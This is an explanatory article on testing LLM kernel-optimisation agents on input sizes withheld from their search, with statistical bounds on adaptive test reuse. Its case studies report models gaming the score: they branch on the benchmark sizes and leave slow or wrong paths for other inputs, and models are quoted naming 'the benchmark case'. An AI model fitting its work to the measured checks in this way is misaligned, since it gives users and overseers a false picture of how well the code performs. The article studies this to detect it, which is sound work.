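# Testing optimisation agents on input sizes withheld from their search

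## What is withheld from the agent, and how is it scored?

An optimisation agent is a language model that repeatedly edits a program, receives measurements of the new version, and tries to raise a score. Two well-known examples, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, search for programs that solve problems in mathematics and algorithm design. Since 2025 researchers have also used such agents to optimise low-level code for graphics processors (GPUs). The score for this code usually comes from running the program at a handful of input sizes, so the final program may be faster in general or only at the sizes the agent had measurements for. To test this, the experimenter can withhold one size during the search and then run the final program at that size.

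A configuration is one setting under which a program runs. It is most often an input size, but it can also be a tensor shape (a tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions), a set of parameters or a distribution of input data. A configuration is visible if its results go back to the agent or decide which version the search keeps. A held-out configuration plays no part in the search, and the experimenter scores the program on it only after the search ends.

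### Why a kernel's speed depends on the size of its input

A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU. Many threads execute it at once, each producing a small part of the output, such as one grid cell. Threads work in groups that share a small amount of fast scratch memory, and each thread keeps its own working values in registers, the fastest storage on the chip. Whoever writes the kernel decides how many threads form a group, how large a block of data (a tile) each group handles, and which data stay in which memory. Choices that work well for one input size can work poorly for another.

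Caches are one reason an optimisation that helps at one input size may not help at another. *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) is a benchmark of ten scientific kernels for Apple's chips, run on an M1 Pro, whose last cache before main memory holds about 24 MB. One kernel computes a three-dimensional Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. On a cube with 32 points to a side, its data takes about 256 KB and fits easily in the cache, so arithmetic limits the speed. At 128 points to a side, the kernel alternates between two arrays of about 16 MB each, which together exceed the cache, so traffic to main memory becomes the limit. Reducing the arithmetic therefore helps a good deal in the small case but hardly at all in the large one.

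Registers run out in a similar way. Another Metal-Sci task, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, draws random samples from a probability distribution in *d* dimensions, and each thread holds the state of one chain of samples. At *d* = 32 that state takes about 512 bytes and competes for register space. When registers run short, the compiler moves values to slower memory.

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes a kernel whose thread groups each cover 128 columns of a matrix. A matrix 128 columns wide needs one group per band of rows, but a matrix 129 columns wide needs two, and the second has only one column of useful work. The kernel also has to test whether each element lies inside the matrix. A programmer who knows that the width will always be a multiple of 128 can delete that test to save time. Size specialisation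 means writing code that is faster at particular sizes because it assumes them.

*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models wrote kernels for ten input sizes, with the size stated in the prompt. The models used essentially the same tile sizes and related parameters for every input size, which reduced speed by a factor of up to 1.76.

### The search loop in Metal-Sci

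Each Metal-Sci task comes with a seed program, which is a working kernel from which the search starts, and with a reference program for the ordinary processor (CPU), whose output defines the right answer. It also comes with three visible sizes and one held-out size. Five of the ten tasks show the pattern:

| Task | Visible sizes | Held-out size |
|---|---|---|
| Heat flow on a square grid | 256², 512², 1024² | 768² |
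| Sound waves in a cube | 64³, 160³, 192³ | 128³ |
| Gravity among *N* bodies | 256, 1024, 2048 | 512 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in *d* dimensions | 8, 16, 32 | 24 |
| Fourier transform of a cube | 32³, 64³, 128³ | 256³ |

The search uses the simplest form of evolutionary search, called (1+1), which keeps one incumbent (the best program so far) and tries one new candidate per round. The seed is the first incumbent. In each round, the model receives the task description, the previous candidate with its results, the incumbent, and a short history of scores, then writes a complete new kernel. The harness, the conventional software around the model, compiles this kernel and runs it at the three visible sizes. At each size, it checks the output against the reference and records the median time of ten runs after three warm-up runs.

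If the code fails to compile, the next prompt contains the compiler's message. If it gives a wrong answer, the prompt contains the input size at which the error occurred and how large the error was. If everything is correct, the harness computes a search score, and the candidate replaces the incumbent only if its score is strictly higher, so the incumbent's score never falls. Most tasks ran for ten rounds, the wave task for 15 and a fluid simulation for 25. Gallego ran the procedure separately with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The models' weights stayed fixed, so information carried over between rounds only through the text of the prompt.

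The text shown to the agent is fairly detailed. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) reprints the prompts for a second suite, Metal-ZK, whose twelve tasks come from cryptography. A sample of the feedback covers three batch sizes of a hashing task. For each size, it shows whether the result was correct, the time in milliseconds, and the speed as a share of what the hardware allows (21.4%, 25.8% and 26.8%). It then gives a combined score of 0.2456. The opening prompt also explains how the harness computes that score. If three correct candidates in a row come within 15% of the incumbent without beating it, the harness adds a notice telling the model to stop making small edits and try a structurally different approach.

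The agent has the rule, the visible sizes and the result at each of them, but no measurement at the held-out size. After the last round, the harness runs the final incumbent at the held-out size and does not include the result in any prompt. It also runs the seed at that size, because the incumbent's speed there means little without a baseline.

### The two scores

Throughput, the amount of work done per second, varies so much with size that the raw figures are awkward to combine. Metal-Sci divides each figure by the roofline, the highest throughput that the hardware's computing speed and memory bandwidth allow for the task. The M1 Pro can perform about 4,500 billion floating-point operations a second and move about 200 GB a second to and from main memory, so a task that performs fewer than about 22 operations per byte moved is limited by memory bandwidth rather than computing speed. The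 heat-flow task moves 8 bytes per cell, so it can update at most 25 billion cells a second when its data come from main memory.

Let $\kappa$ stand for a kernel and $\sigma$ for a configuration. Write $a(\kappa,\sigma)$ for the throughput that the harness measures and $c(\sigma)$ for the roofline, so that $f(\kappa,\sigma)=a(\kappa,\sigma)/c(\sigma)$ is the fraction of the roofline that the kernel reaches. Let $\chi(\kappa,\sigma)$ equal 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is wrong. With visible sizes $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\sigma_3$, the search score is

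$$S(\kappa)=\bigl[f(\kappa,\sigma_1)\,f(\kappa,\sigma_2)\,f(\kappa,\sigma_3)\bigr]^{1/3}\;\chi(\kappa,\sigma_1)\,\chi(\kappa,\sigma_2)\,\chi(\kappa,\sigma_3).$$

In words: take the geometric mean of the three fractions (multiply them and take the cube root), and set the whole score to zero if the output is wrong at any size. The held-out score is the same quantity at the single unseen size $\sigma^{*}$:

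$$\Phi(\kappa)=f(\kappa,\sigma^{*})\;\chi(\kappa,\sigma^{*}).$$

Because the score is multiplied by $\chi$, speed cannot make up for a wrong answer. Under the geometric mean, doubling the speed at any one size multiplies the score by the cube root of 2, about 1.26, whether the kernel was running near its ceiling at that size or far below it. Gallego uses the geometric mean to discourage fitting to one size, but it only partly does so. A kernel that doubles its speed at one size and loses a tenth of its speed at each of the other two still raises its score by about 17%, and the loop promotes it.

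The roofline itself has less influence on the search than one might expect. For two correct kernels the ceilings cancel when one score is divided by the other:

$$\frac{S(\kappa)}{S(\kappa_0)}=\left[\frac{a(\kappa,\sigma_1)}{a(\kappa_0,\sigma_1)}\cdot\frac{a(\kappa,\sigma_2)}{a(\kappa_0,\sigma_2)}\cdot\frac{a(\kappa,\sigma_3)}{a(\kappa_0,\sigma_3)}\right]^{1/3}.$$

Measured throughput alone determines which candidate wins. The ceilings only show how much room for improvement is left at each size, so errors in them do not affect the outcome. They are approximate. In the fluid simulation, Opus 4.7's final kernel reached 1.22 times the ceiling on a 256² grid, because the fixed ceiling is based on traffic to main memory and a grid that small stays in the cache.

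The ratio above is the self-speedup on the visible sizes when $\kappa_0$ is the seed and $\kappa$ is the final program. The corresponding ratio on the held-out size is $\Phi(\kappa)/\Phi(\kappa_0)$. A win is a search that ends with a self-speedup of at least 1.05 on the visible configurations. A win counts as a transfer if, on the held-out configuration, the final program is also correct and at least 1.05 times as fast as the seed.

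An invented three-round search illustrates the rules. The visible input sizes are 256, 512 and 1024, and each entry is a fraction of the roofline.

| Program | 256 | 512 | 1024 | Search score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | first incumbent |
| Candidate 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 | promoted |
| Candidate 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | wrong | 0 | rejected |
| Candidate 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | promoted |

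Candidate 2 is by far the fastest program at the two smaller sizes, but it fails at 1024, so it scores zero and the next prompt reports an error at that size. If it had been correct there and as fast as candidate 1, it would have scored 0.57 and won the search. Candidate 3 is slower than candidate 1 at 1024 but replaces it because the gains at the smaller sizes outweigh that loss. The search ends with a self-speedup of 0.40/0.20 = 2.

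The harness then runs the seed and candidate 3 at the held-out size, 768. Suppose the seed reaches 0.30 there. If candidate 3 reaches 0.60, the whole gain has carried over. If it reaches 0.45, the held-out self-speedup is 1.5. The win still counts as a transfer, but the generalisation gap, the share of the visible speedup that was lost, is a quarter. If it reaches only 0.24, it is slower than the seed at 768, although it was twice as fast at 512 and equally fast at 1024. The visible scores would be the same in all three cases.

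### How a held-out size differs from a test set

The procedure resembles the usual practice in machine learning of fitting a model to training data and then measuring it on a separate test set, though the comparison can mislead. Gallego borrows the vocabulary and calls the visible sizes "in-distribution".

A kernel receives the input size as one of its parameters and uses it to determine where the data end. An `if` statement can therefore check whether the size is 256 and, if so, jump to a routine written only for 256. This is configuration fingerprinting, which means making a program behave differently depending on which benchmark configuration it is running on. A neural network can also memorise its training examples, but it has to recognise them from their content, whereas a kernel gets the identifying number as an input. Metal-ZK's task descriptions require code that works for whatever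 parameters arrive at run time, but Gallego points out that the kernel can still read from those parameters which configuration it is running on.

The other difference is where the cases come from. A test set is normally a random sample, often of thousands of examples, from the same source as the training data, so statistical theory can be used to calculate a margin of error for the average. Metal-Sci has four sizes per task, and Gallego picked all of them by hand rather than sampling them. The result therefore gives no margin of error for other sizes, and timing the kernel more carefully does not provide one. How far the held-out score applies to sizes that nobody ran is a judgement that depends on what the code does and where the held-out size lies. In nine of the ten Metal-Sci tasks, it lies between the smallest and largest visible sizes, and only in the Fourier transform task does it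 go beyond them.

Hand-picking, though, lets the experimenter target a suspected weakness. Several Metal-ZK tasks withhold something other than a size. One hashing task shows the agent SHA3-256, a standard function with a 32-byte output, and withholds SHAKE128, a related function with different settings and, in this test, a 256-byte output. Another uses a number of inputs for which the agent already has results and changes only the distribution of their values, from uniform to heavily skewed. A random draw from the visible range would never have produced either case.

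### From one size to withheld sizes

Early benchmarks for machine-written kernels had no other input sizes to withhold. In *KernelBench*, Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) collected 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and asked language models for faster replacements. Each task fixes the shape of its input. The harness checks a kernel on five random inputs of that shape and times it against PyTorch at the same shape. They fixed the shape deliberately, because the best kernel for a task depends on the size and number format of its data. A kernel that works only at that shape is therefore a fair solution to the task. However, results at one shape are a poor basis for claims about kernels in general, and Lange and colleagues object that tasks with a single configuration are unsuitable for discovering general-purpose kernels.

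Lange and colleagues published their alternative, robust-kbench, in September 2025. They had first run their own agent on 200 KernelBench tasks, with an average speedup of 3.13 over PyTorch, which fell to 1.49 once they excluded tasks with defects such as nearly constant outputs or wasteful baselines. Those defects had little to do with input size, but robust-kbench also checks each kernel for correctness under several input shapes and several ways of initialising the network's weights. One task computes gradients for a single layer of a neural network. Its basic configuration has a batch of 64 examples, 128 inputs and 10 outputs, and the wider set adds a batch of 4 and layers 4,096 wide.

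In these experiments, the agent optimised running time on only one configuration, so a kernel had to be correct at several shapes but fast at just one. The agent ran for ten generations of eight proposals each. Other language models screened every batch for likely errors, and the four most promising kernels were tested on an NVIDIA H100. Lange and colleagues then timed the finished kernels at shapes the search had not used, which is the essential step in a test on withheld sizes. Two simple operations, a normalisation layer and a small linear layer, lost performance at the new shapes, while a more complex block from an image-recognition network kept its advantage. Lange and colleagues present this as a sign of overfitting, but there were too few tasks to estimate a failure rate.

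In May 2026, Metal-Sci made that step a fixed part of every task and measured both speed and correctness on three visible sizes. Gallego compares it with six other benchmarks for machine-written kernels, including KernelBench. Five have no cross-size requirement in their scoring, and the sixth, KernelCraft, varies the configuration. Also in May, Younesian and colleagues released AgentKernelArena. *D2K-Bench* (2026) places it among the benchmarks that analyse how well agents generalise. Metal-ZK followed in August.

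*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) keeps the shapes fixed in its hidden test and changes the values inside the tensors. This catches kernels that exploit regularities in the test data, including kernels that a test with new shapes can miss. A kernel that passes may still be slow or wrong at other shapes.

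## How does a program come to fit only the sizes it was measured on?

The search score in Metal-Sci depends only on how a kernel behaves at three sizes. If an edit doubles the speed at every other size but changes nothing at those three, the score stays the same and the loop discards the edit, unless timing noise happens to favour it. The loop promotes an edit that gains 5% at those three sizes even if it makes the kernel ten times slower, or wrong, at every other size. By the end of the search, the code that runs at those three sizes has had ten rounds of work, and the rest of the kernel is whatever the model last happened to write.

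The feedback also favours programs that fit only the visible sizes. When a program gives a wrong answer at a visible size, the model receives a message and can repair the error in the next round, but it receives no message about wrong answers at other sizes.

This can happen without the model setting out to cheat. The Metal-ZK prompts never suggest exploiting the benchmark, and the models gave their reasons openly. Gallego quotes Opus 4.7 introducing a branch as "Specialize the d=2 fast path (the benchmark case)", and GPT-5.5 justifying another because "the benchmark sizes are already known". The models evidently knew which configurations counted, but promotion doesn't depend on the model's reasons, so the same code would have been promoted if the model had written it by accident.

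A program can become specialised gradually. *ForgeStencil* (2026) describes an agent that optimises stencils, which are programs that update each cell of a grid from its neighbours. In a run of 321 rounds, the agent first got one kernel working and later split it into branches for particular shapes, as each split raised the measured speed. This evidence comes from the log of a single run, and nobody varied the reward to test whether the branches would have appeared anyway.

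*Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) comes closer to such a test. Its agent, KernelSeek, spent two days on a kernel for attention, the central operation in most language models, using one grid of 40 test cases. It then switched to another agent's set of 26 configurations. The kernel ran at 0.009 times the speed of FlashAttention-3, a hand-optimised library, on this new set because it sent some of the configurations to a scalar fallback, plain code that does not use the GPU's fast matrix hardware. Once the new configurations counted towards the score, the agent worked on them and reached 0.96 times the library's speed after 21 hours and 1.13 times after 68, of which about 27 were idle. The slow path stayed slow until the agent had measurements for it, although this was a single run and the configurations differed in memory layout as well as size.

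### A Fourier transform with three fast sizes

GPT-5.5's final kernel for the three-dimensional Fourier transform ran 2.95 times as fast as the seed on the visible cubes, by far the largest gain any model made on that task. But on the held-out cube, with 256 points to a side, it ran at 0.23 times the seed's speed.

The task breaks a cube of side $N$ into lines of $N$ numbers and transforms every line along the first axis, then the second, then the third. The direct method computes each output of a line as a weighted sum of all $N$ inputs, which takes $N$ complex multiplications per output. A fast Fourier transform shares partial results between outputs and takes roughly one multiplication per output in each of its $\log_2 N$ stages.

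GPT-5.5 wrote three fast routines, for $N=32$, 64 and 128. A short chain of `if` statements compares $N$ with those numbers and calls the matching routine. Any other value goes to the direct method. At $N=256$, the arithmetic for each output therefore grows by a factor of

$$\frac{N}{\log_2 N}=\frac{256}{8}=32.$$

For one line, that means 256 × 256 = 65,536 multiplications instead of 2,048. The cube has 65,536 lines along each of its three axes, so the total rises from about 0.4 billion to about 12.9 billion. These figures understate the fallback's work, because its loop performs a second complex multiplication at each step to advance the angle.

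The measured slowdown was only about 4.3-fold, probably because the seed had arithmetic capacity to spare. At this size each of the two arrays takes about 134 MB, so the seed spends much of its time waiting for main memory, as it does at 128 points to a side. The direct method adds enough arithmetic to use up the spare capacity and far exceed it.

GPT-5.5 chose a poor fallback, and the score did not reward a better one. The fast routines read their weights from a precomputed table of 64 entries, which covers lines of up to 128 points, so they could not simply be extended. But the seed already contained a fast transform that worked at 256, and GPT-5.5 could have kept it for all other sizes, with much the same visible score and a held-out result near 1. The direct method it used instead is correct at every $N$, so the kernel would have passed a test of correctness alone.

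Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the same problem without fixed sizes. For the first five stages, its kernel passes values directly between threads that run in step, and a loop then handles however many stages remain. A line of 128 points needs seven stages and a line of 256 needs eight, so the larger cube takes one more pass through the loop. Its gain was smaller, at 1.19 times on the visible cubes, but it carried over to the held-out cube, at 1.20 times.

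### A sampler that treats 24 dimensions as 32

Opus 4.7's kernel for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is fast at the held-out size but gives wrong results. The sampler's inner loop multiplies a $d \times d$ matrix by a vector. For five rounds Opus made little progress, and its kernels reached 2 to 4% of the chip's peak. These kernels set aside room for 32 dimensions even when the problem had only eight.

In the sixth round, Opus turned the dimension into a constant fixed at compile time. The compiler can then write out every step of the loops and reserve exactly as much storage as they need. At $d=8$, the speed rose from 121 to 970 billion operations a second in that round. However, each dimension now needs its own compiled copy of the routine, plus a few lines of code to choose between the copies. Opus wrote copies for 8, 16 and 32, and its selection code uses the copy for 32 for every dimension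 other than 8 and 16.

During the search, 32 was the only size covered by "everything else", so the code passed every check. At $d=24$ it runs the 32-dimensional routine on 24-dimensional data. In the excerpt that Gallego prints, the routine reads the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ from position $32i+j$. If the matrix is stored in rows of 24, the entry is actually at $24i+j$. The routine then starts reading the second row eight places too late and the third row sixteen places too late, and it eventually reads past the end of the matrix. The program does not crash and returns numbers that look like samples, but their covariance (how the dimensions vary together) is about ten standard deviations from the right value.

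| Model | Treatment of *d* | Visible speedup | Held-out result (*d* = 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Copies for 8, 16 and 32; all else goes to 32 | 10.6× | Wrong samples |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | A general routine that reads *d* at run time | 10.7× | 17.6× |
| GPT-5.5 | Copies for 8, 16, 24 and 32, plus a general routine | 7.19× | 18.6× |

Gemini's general routine did not slow its kernel on the visible sizes. Gallego's paper is inconsistent about what else the kernel contained. The main text describes fixed-size copies with a general fallback, but an appendix describes only the general routine. The main text is more consistent with the kernel's speed, because a kernel without fixed-size copies would have had difficulty matching Opus's. In both accounts, $d=24$ ran through the general routine, which was written to handle such sizes.

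GPT-5.5's result is harder to interpret. The visible dimensions are 8, 16 and 32, and GPT-5.5 also wrote a copy for 24, the missing multiple of eight. The held-out run used that copy. It succeeded, but this tells us little about how fast the kernel would be at $d=20$, where it would have to use the general routine.

### Branches that receive unequal work

For his second paper, Gallego had a language model examine the code and full search record of every win in the two suites that failed to transfer, and then reviewed its conclusions. He finds three kinds of failure, excluding cases where a task description had revealed the configuration and cases where the held-out configuration left no room for an improvement to show.

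In the most common case, a kernel has one path for the visible configurations and another for the rest. Both are correct, but only the first is fast. The Fourier transform is one example. Another is Opus 4.7's kernel for sumcheck, a cryptographic method of verifying a long sum without recomputing it. One step multiplies $d$ tables of numbers together, modulo a prime. All visible configurations have $d=2$, and the held-out one has $d=3$ and a different prime. In the fourth round, Opus added a path for $d=2$ that needs three multiplications per pair of entries and no loop, and left a general loop for other values of $d$. The final kernel was 8.14 times as fast as the seed on the visible configurations and 0.90 times as fast on the held-out one.

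The task description forbade kernels from fixing configuration values as constants in the code, which was meant to prevent this. Opus's kernel follows that rule by reading $d$ when it starts, but it then checks whether $d$ is 2.

Gallego repeated this search once, varying only the randomness in the model's output. The new winner had no test for $d=2$. Instead, Opus had rewritten multiplication for the visible prime and left the seed's routine in place for the other. The speedups were 5.3 on the visible configurations and 0.89 on the held-out one. When Gallego timed the two primes separately, the kernel was 3.7 to 11 times as fast as the seed with the visible prime and 0.85 to 1.17 times as fast with the other. One repetition is not much evidence, but it suggests that removing a particular `if` statement would not have solved the problem, since the second search produced a program specialised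 to the measured configurations without one.

GPT-5.5 did something similar with two grid simulations, one of a magnet and one of a fluid. It added faster paths for visible grid widths that are powers of two, such as 256. The held-out grids, 1,536 and 192 cells wide, match none of those widths. The magnet kernel fell from 1.09 to 0.88 and the fluid kernel from 1.33 to 1.01.

A kernel can fail in this way without any new branch. Another Metal-ZK task multiplies elements of GF(2^128), a finite number system used in encryption, with an operation that Apple's GPUs have no instruction for. Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared routine that multiplies two 64-bit pieces. The new version works through one piece four bits at a time and looks up each partial product in a 16-entry table, and every thread keeps its own table. The compiler inserts a copy of the routine wherever the kernel uses it. In the visible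 configurations there are three copies per thread, the tables fit in registers, and the kernel is 2.10 times as fast as the seed. The held-out configuration uses a larger number system, GF(2^256), which needs 15 copies. The tables no longer fit in registers, and the speed drops to 0.34 times the seed's.

The answers are still correct, and a reviewer who searched the code for suspicious comparisons would find none. In ten rounds of reasoning, Opus never mentioned the larger number system. Gallego counts this as unequal work on two paths, since the measurements covered only one. A second model, which graded the cases without seeing the first grades, identified the same cause but classed the case as a strategy fitted to the data.

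A kernel did not have to lose speed at GF(2^256) to be fast at GF(2^128). Gemini's kernel, which used a more efficient multiplication method, achieved a speedup of 3.44 times on the visible configurations and 4.13 on the held-out one, and GPT-5.5's achieved 4.25 and 4.49. Both beat Opus on the configurations that Opus had tuned for. When Gallego ran Opus again on this task, none of its ten candidates beat the seed, so the original win was probably due largely to chance.

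A kernel with many branches does not necessarily fail on shapes its search did not target. *ForgeStencil* compares the performance of its shape-specific kernels on cubes, which the search had covered well, with their performance on long slabs and thin blocks, which it had not targeted. The average speedup over the best existing code was 4.11 on the cubes and 4.04 on the other shapes, and the lowest speedup was 3.42 and 2.70 respectively. Performance on an unfamiliar shape depends on the quality of the code that the kernel runs for it, which was evidently good in this case.

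### Errors in code that never ran

In the second kind of failure, the unmeasured path gives wrong answers. Opus's sampler is one example. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the other example in a Metal-ZK task, which involves proving that every value in a list appears in a given table. The visible configurations all use one prime, and the held-out configuration uses another, $p=2^{31}-2^{27}+1$. Gemini wrote code for both primes.

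Division is slow on a GPU, so the code finds remainders by Barrett reduction. It multiplies $x$ by a precomputed constant close to $2^{64}/p$ and drops the last 64 bits, which gives the quotient of $x$ by $p$ or a number very close to it. Subtracting that quotient times $p$ from $x$ leaves the remainder. For this prime $p$, the constant should be 9,162,596,893. Gemini's was off by 5, which is enough to make some quotients wrong. The kernel was 36.5 times as fast as the seed on the visible configurations but failed on the held-out one.

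GPT-5.5 used the right constant in the same task. Its kernel was 46 times as fast as the seed on the visible configurations and 27.2 times as fast on the held-out one. Both models wrote a separate path for a prime that the search would never try, but the other model got the constant wrong. A single round of feedback would probably have exposed an error this large, because the harness requires every output in this suite to match exactly.

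Simpler mistakes can go unnoticed in the same way when the input shape is fixed. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) includes one in softmax, which turns a row of numbers into probabilities by dividing each number's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. Kernels often process a row in blocks of fixed length and fill any spare slots at the end. If a row has 100 numbers and the block has 128 slots, the 28 spare slots should hold minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. If the code fills them with zeros instead, each adds $e^0=1$ to the sum, so the sum is 28 too large and every probability is too small. A row of exactly 128 numbers leaves no spare slots, so the kernel passes the test.

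The study planted this error and eight others in test kernels, and a checker that generates a range of valid input shapes caught all nine. The result shows what a test at one shape can miss but, because the errors were deliberate, not how often models make such mistakes.

### Strategies that depend on the data

In the third kind of failure, the kernel treats all configurations alike but relies on a property that the visible ones share. The clearest case is a Metal-ZK task that sorts points on a curve into buckets. The algorithm cuts each of many large numbers into 16-bit pieces. Each piece determines a bucket, and the kernel adds the number's corresponding point to that bucket. The best way to combine additions to the same bucket depends on how many there are.

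In the visible configurations the numbers are uniformly random, so the points spread thinly over the buckets. The held-out configuration draws its 16,384 numbers from a Zipf distribution, in which a few values are very common and most are rare. About 38% of the additions go to a single bucket, which receives more than 6,000 points for each set of pieces.

Gemini's kernel gives each bucket to one thread, which adds its points one after another. That works well with about one point per thread but badly with 6,000, and the speedup fell from 6.87 to 1.02. Opus's kernel collects the points in a shared list with room for the number expected under uniform data, and switches to a slow path if the list overflows. The list never overflows with uniform data, but the crowded buckets in Zipf data overflow it, and the speedup fell from 8.36 to 1.18, which still counts as a transfer. Neither kernel was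 slower than the seed, probably because the seed also assigns one thread to each bucket and has the same weakness.

Gallego also puts two of Opus's grid simulations in this group, and for these the shared property is size. In the magnet simulation, Opus moved a small table into the fast memory that a group of threads shares. This sped up the kernel on the smallest visible grid but slowed it to 0.96 times the seed's speed on both larger ones. The search score, a geometric mean over the three grids, still rose by a factor of 1.13, which implies a speedup of $1.13^3/0.96^2$, or about 1.57, on the smallest. On the held-out grid, which is between the two larger ones in size, the kernel ran at 0.94 times the seed's speed. The fluid simulation went from 1.46 in the search to 0.97 on its held-out grid.

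The second grader took these small losses for noise. Gallego keeps his classification because the losses are all in the same direction, which is reasonable but not decisive. In the magnet simulation, at least, checking the three visible sizes separately would already have given a warning, because the gain came from only one of them.

### Do the timings or the prompt cause it?

The agents in these searches received both the list of visible sizes and the timings at each size, either of which could lead them to specialise. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* is a partial comparison, because its models were told the size but received no timings. The researchers asked two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder-Next, for three kernels at ten sizes each, with 20 attempts per size at each of three randomness settings. One version of the prompt gave the size only in the reference code, while the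 other ended with an instruction to treat those dimensions as the main target.

The instruction made no measurable difference. In one of the three tasks, about 80% of the kernels used groups of 256 threads, whatever the size. The share of correct kernels also stayed roughly constant across sizes. For softmax, 256 threads was the best choice for an input of 256 × 4,096 and caused a slowdown of only 1% at 32 × 512. The worst slowdown, the factor of 1.76, came at 1,024 × 16,384, where the best choice was 1,024 threads. In matrix multiplication, the tile size the models used most often caused a slowdown of 3% on the smallest matrices and about two-thirds on the largest. These kernels adapt too little to the size they were meant for, which is the opposite fault to that of GPT-5.5's Fourier transform.

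This is weak evidence that timings drive specialisation and a size in the prompt does not. The Metal experiments used stronger models, different tasks and a different programming language, and any of these could explain the difference. A model given only one size also has no reason to write a separate branch for each of three sizes. The researchers counted only settings such as thread numbers and tile sizes, so they may have missed other ways in which a kernel depends on its input size.

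A second experiment in the same paper makes the simple version of the view less plausible, because timings alone did not make gpt-oss-120b good at fitting a kernel to its input size. The researchers fixed the kernel code and let the model choose only the settings, with 50 trials and a timing after each. The model still searched a narrow range. In softmax, 84% of its proposals for the number of threads fell in the lowest band of values, compared with 14% for Optuna-TPE, a conventional search program. Optuna-TPE found the faster kernel in 14 of 18 cases.

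The prompt can matter too. Some Metal-ZK descriptions named held-out configurations, and models wrote branches for them. When Gallego deleted the names, those branches disappeared. *KernelBench-Verified* defends showing models the shape of the data by arguing that fast kernels depend on it, so a sufficiently capable model might specialise from the prompt alone. Plausibly, the prompt shows which cases exist, and the timings determine which of them the model optimises. Testing this would require running the same model on the same tasks with and without timings for each size, which none of these studies did.

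## How far can repeated scoring inflate the visible result?

By the last round of a Metal-Sci search, results on three input sizes have shaped the program, and the search score is measured on those same sizes. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse of a test set. Since 2014 they have worked out how much it can inflate a score, mostly for machine-learning models tested on labelled examples, and their reasoning also applies to programs tested on input sizes.

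### Why a reused test set becomes unreliable

Suppose a tester draws $N$ cases at random from some population and runs a program on each, and every result lies in a range of width $B$. If the program existed before the draw, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured average exceeds the true one by more than $t$:

$$P(\text{measured}-\text{true}>t)\;\le\;e^{-2Nt^2/B^2}.$$

If many programs are all written before the test cases are drawn, the chance that at least one of them looks better than it is by more than $t$ is at most the sum of the individual chances. The bound on each chance shrinks exponentially as cases are added, so the number of cases needed grows only slowly with the number of programs. At 95% confidence, a test of a thousand programs needs about 3.3 times as many cases as a test of one.

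The calculation no longer holds once somebody uses earlier scores to write a new program. Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate this in *The Ladder* with an attack on the leaderboard of a machine-learning competition, where an entrant submits a list of labels and learns what share of them is right. An entrant who knows nothing about the subject submits random lists of yes/no labels and keeps those that score above 50%. The final entry uses the majority label from the kept lists for each item. Each kept list matches slightly more than half of the hidden labels by luck, and the majority vote combines these small advantages.

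If a leaderboard uses 4,000 labels, 400 random lists are enough to raise the final entry's score to about 57%, whereas the luckiest single list would reach only about 52%. On any other examples, the final entry still does no better than chance. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, using 4,000 for the leaderboard. The leaderboard score became strongly biased, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%. The false gain grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$ for $k$ entries and $n$ labels.

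### Limiting what each answer reveals

The formal study of the problem began with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues described a test set that an analyst can safely use many times. The analyst explores a training set freely but can use the test set, called the holdout, only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each model, the algorithm compares the average scores on the two sets. If they agree to within a threshold, such as 0.01, it returns the training score, which the analyst could have computed anyway. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. After it has done this a fixed number of times, it stops answering.

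The analyst therefore learns little about the holdout unless a model has overfitted. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of overfitted models grows no faster than the square of that size.

Blum and Hardt's simpler remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if an entry beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. On a scale from 0 to 1 with a margin of 0.01, the published score can change only about a hundred times, however many entries arrive, so there are comparatively few score histories an entrant could have seen. The worst-case error is of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, so it grows with the logarithm of the number of entries instead of the square root of that number. No method can do better than order $(\log k/n)^{1/2}$. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt,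 2017) narrowed the gap with a randomised version whose error falls as $n^{-0.4}$.

Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 entries from a real competition through the Ladder. The rankings nearly matched the official ones, and the differences were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the replay shows only that the Ladder does no harm in an ordinary contest. The evidence that it helps comes from the simulated attack, in which the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance.

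Like the Ladder, Metal-Sci's loop changes the incumbent only when a candidate improves on it. But it doesn't require the improvement to exceed a margin, and the prompt includes the timing at every visible size whether or not the candidate replaced the incumbent.

### A bound for program search

In an appendix to *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego applies this reasoning to an agent that writes programs. The harness draws $N$ configurations at random from a population and uses them for the whole search. $B$ is the width of the range in which each result lies, so $B=1$ if the result is a fraction of the roofline between 0 and 1. $\beta$ is the probability of error that the tester accepts. $k$ is the total feedback in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The bound is

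$$r=B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2+\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\beta$, no candidate in the search has a measured average more than $r$ above its true average over the whole population of configurations. A cautious tester therefore has to allow for inflation of $r$.

The proof counts the possible histories of the search. If the random numbers that the model uses to generate text are fixed, the first candidate is settled, and the second depends only on the feedback to the first. With one bit of feedback per round, there are two possible second candidates, four possible third candidates, and so on. Over ten rounds that makes 1,023 candidates, or 1,024 with the seed program. Gallego uses a slightly looser general limit of $2^{k+1}$, which is 2,048 here.

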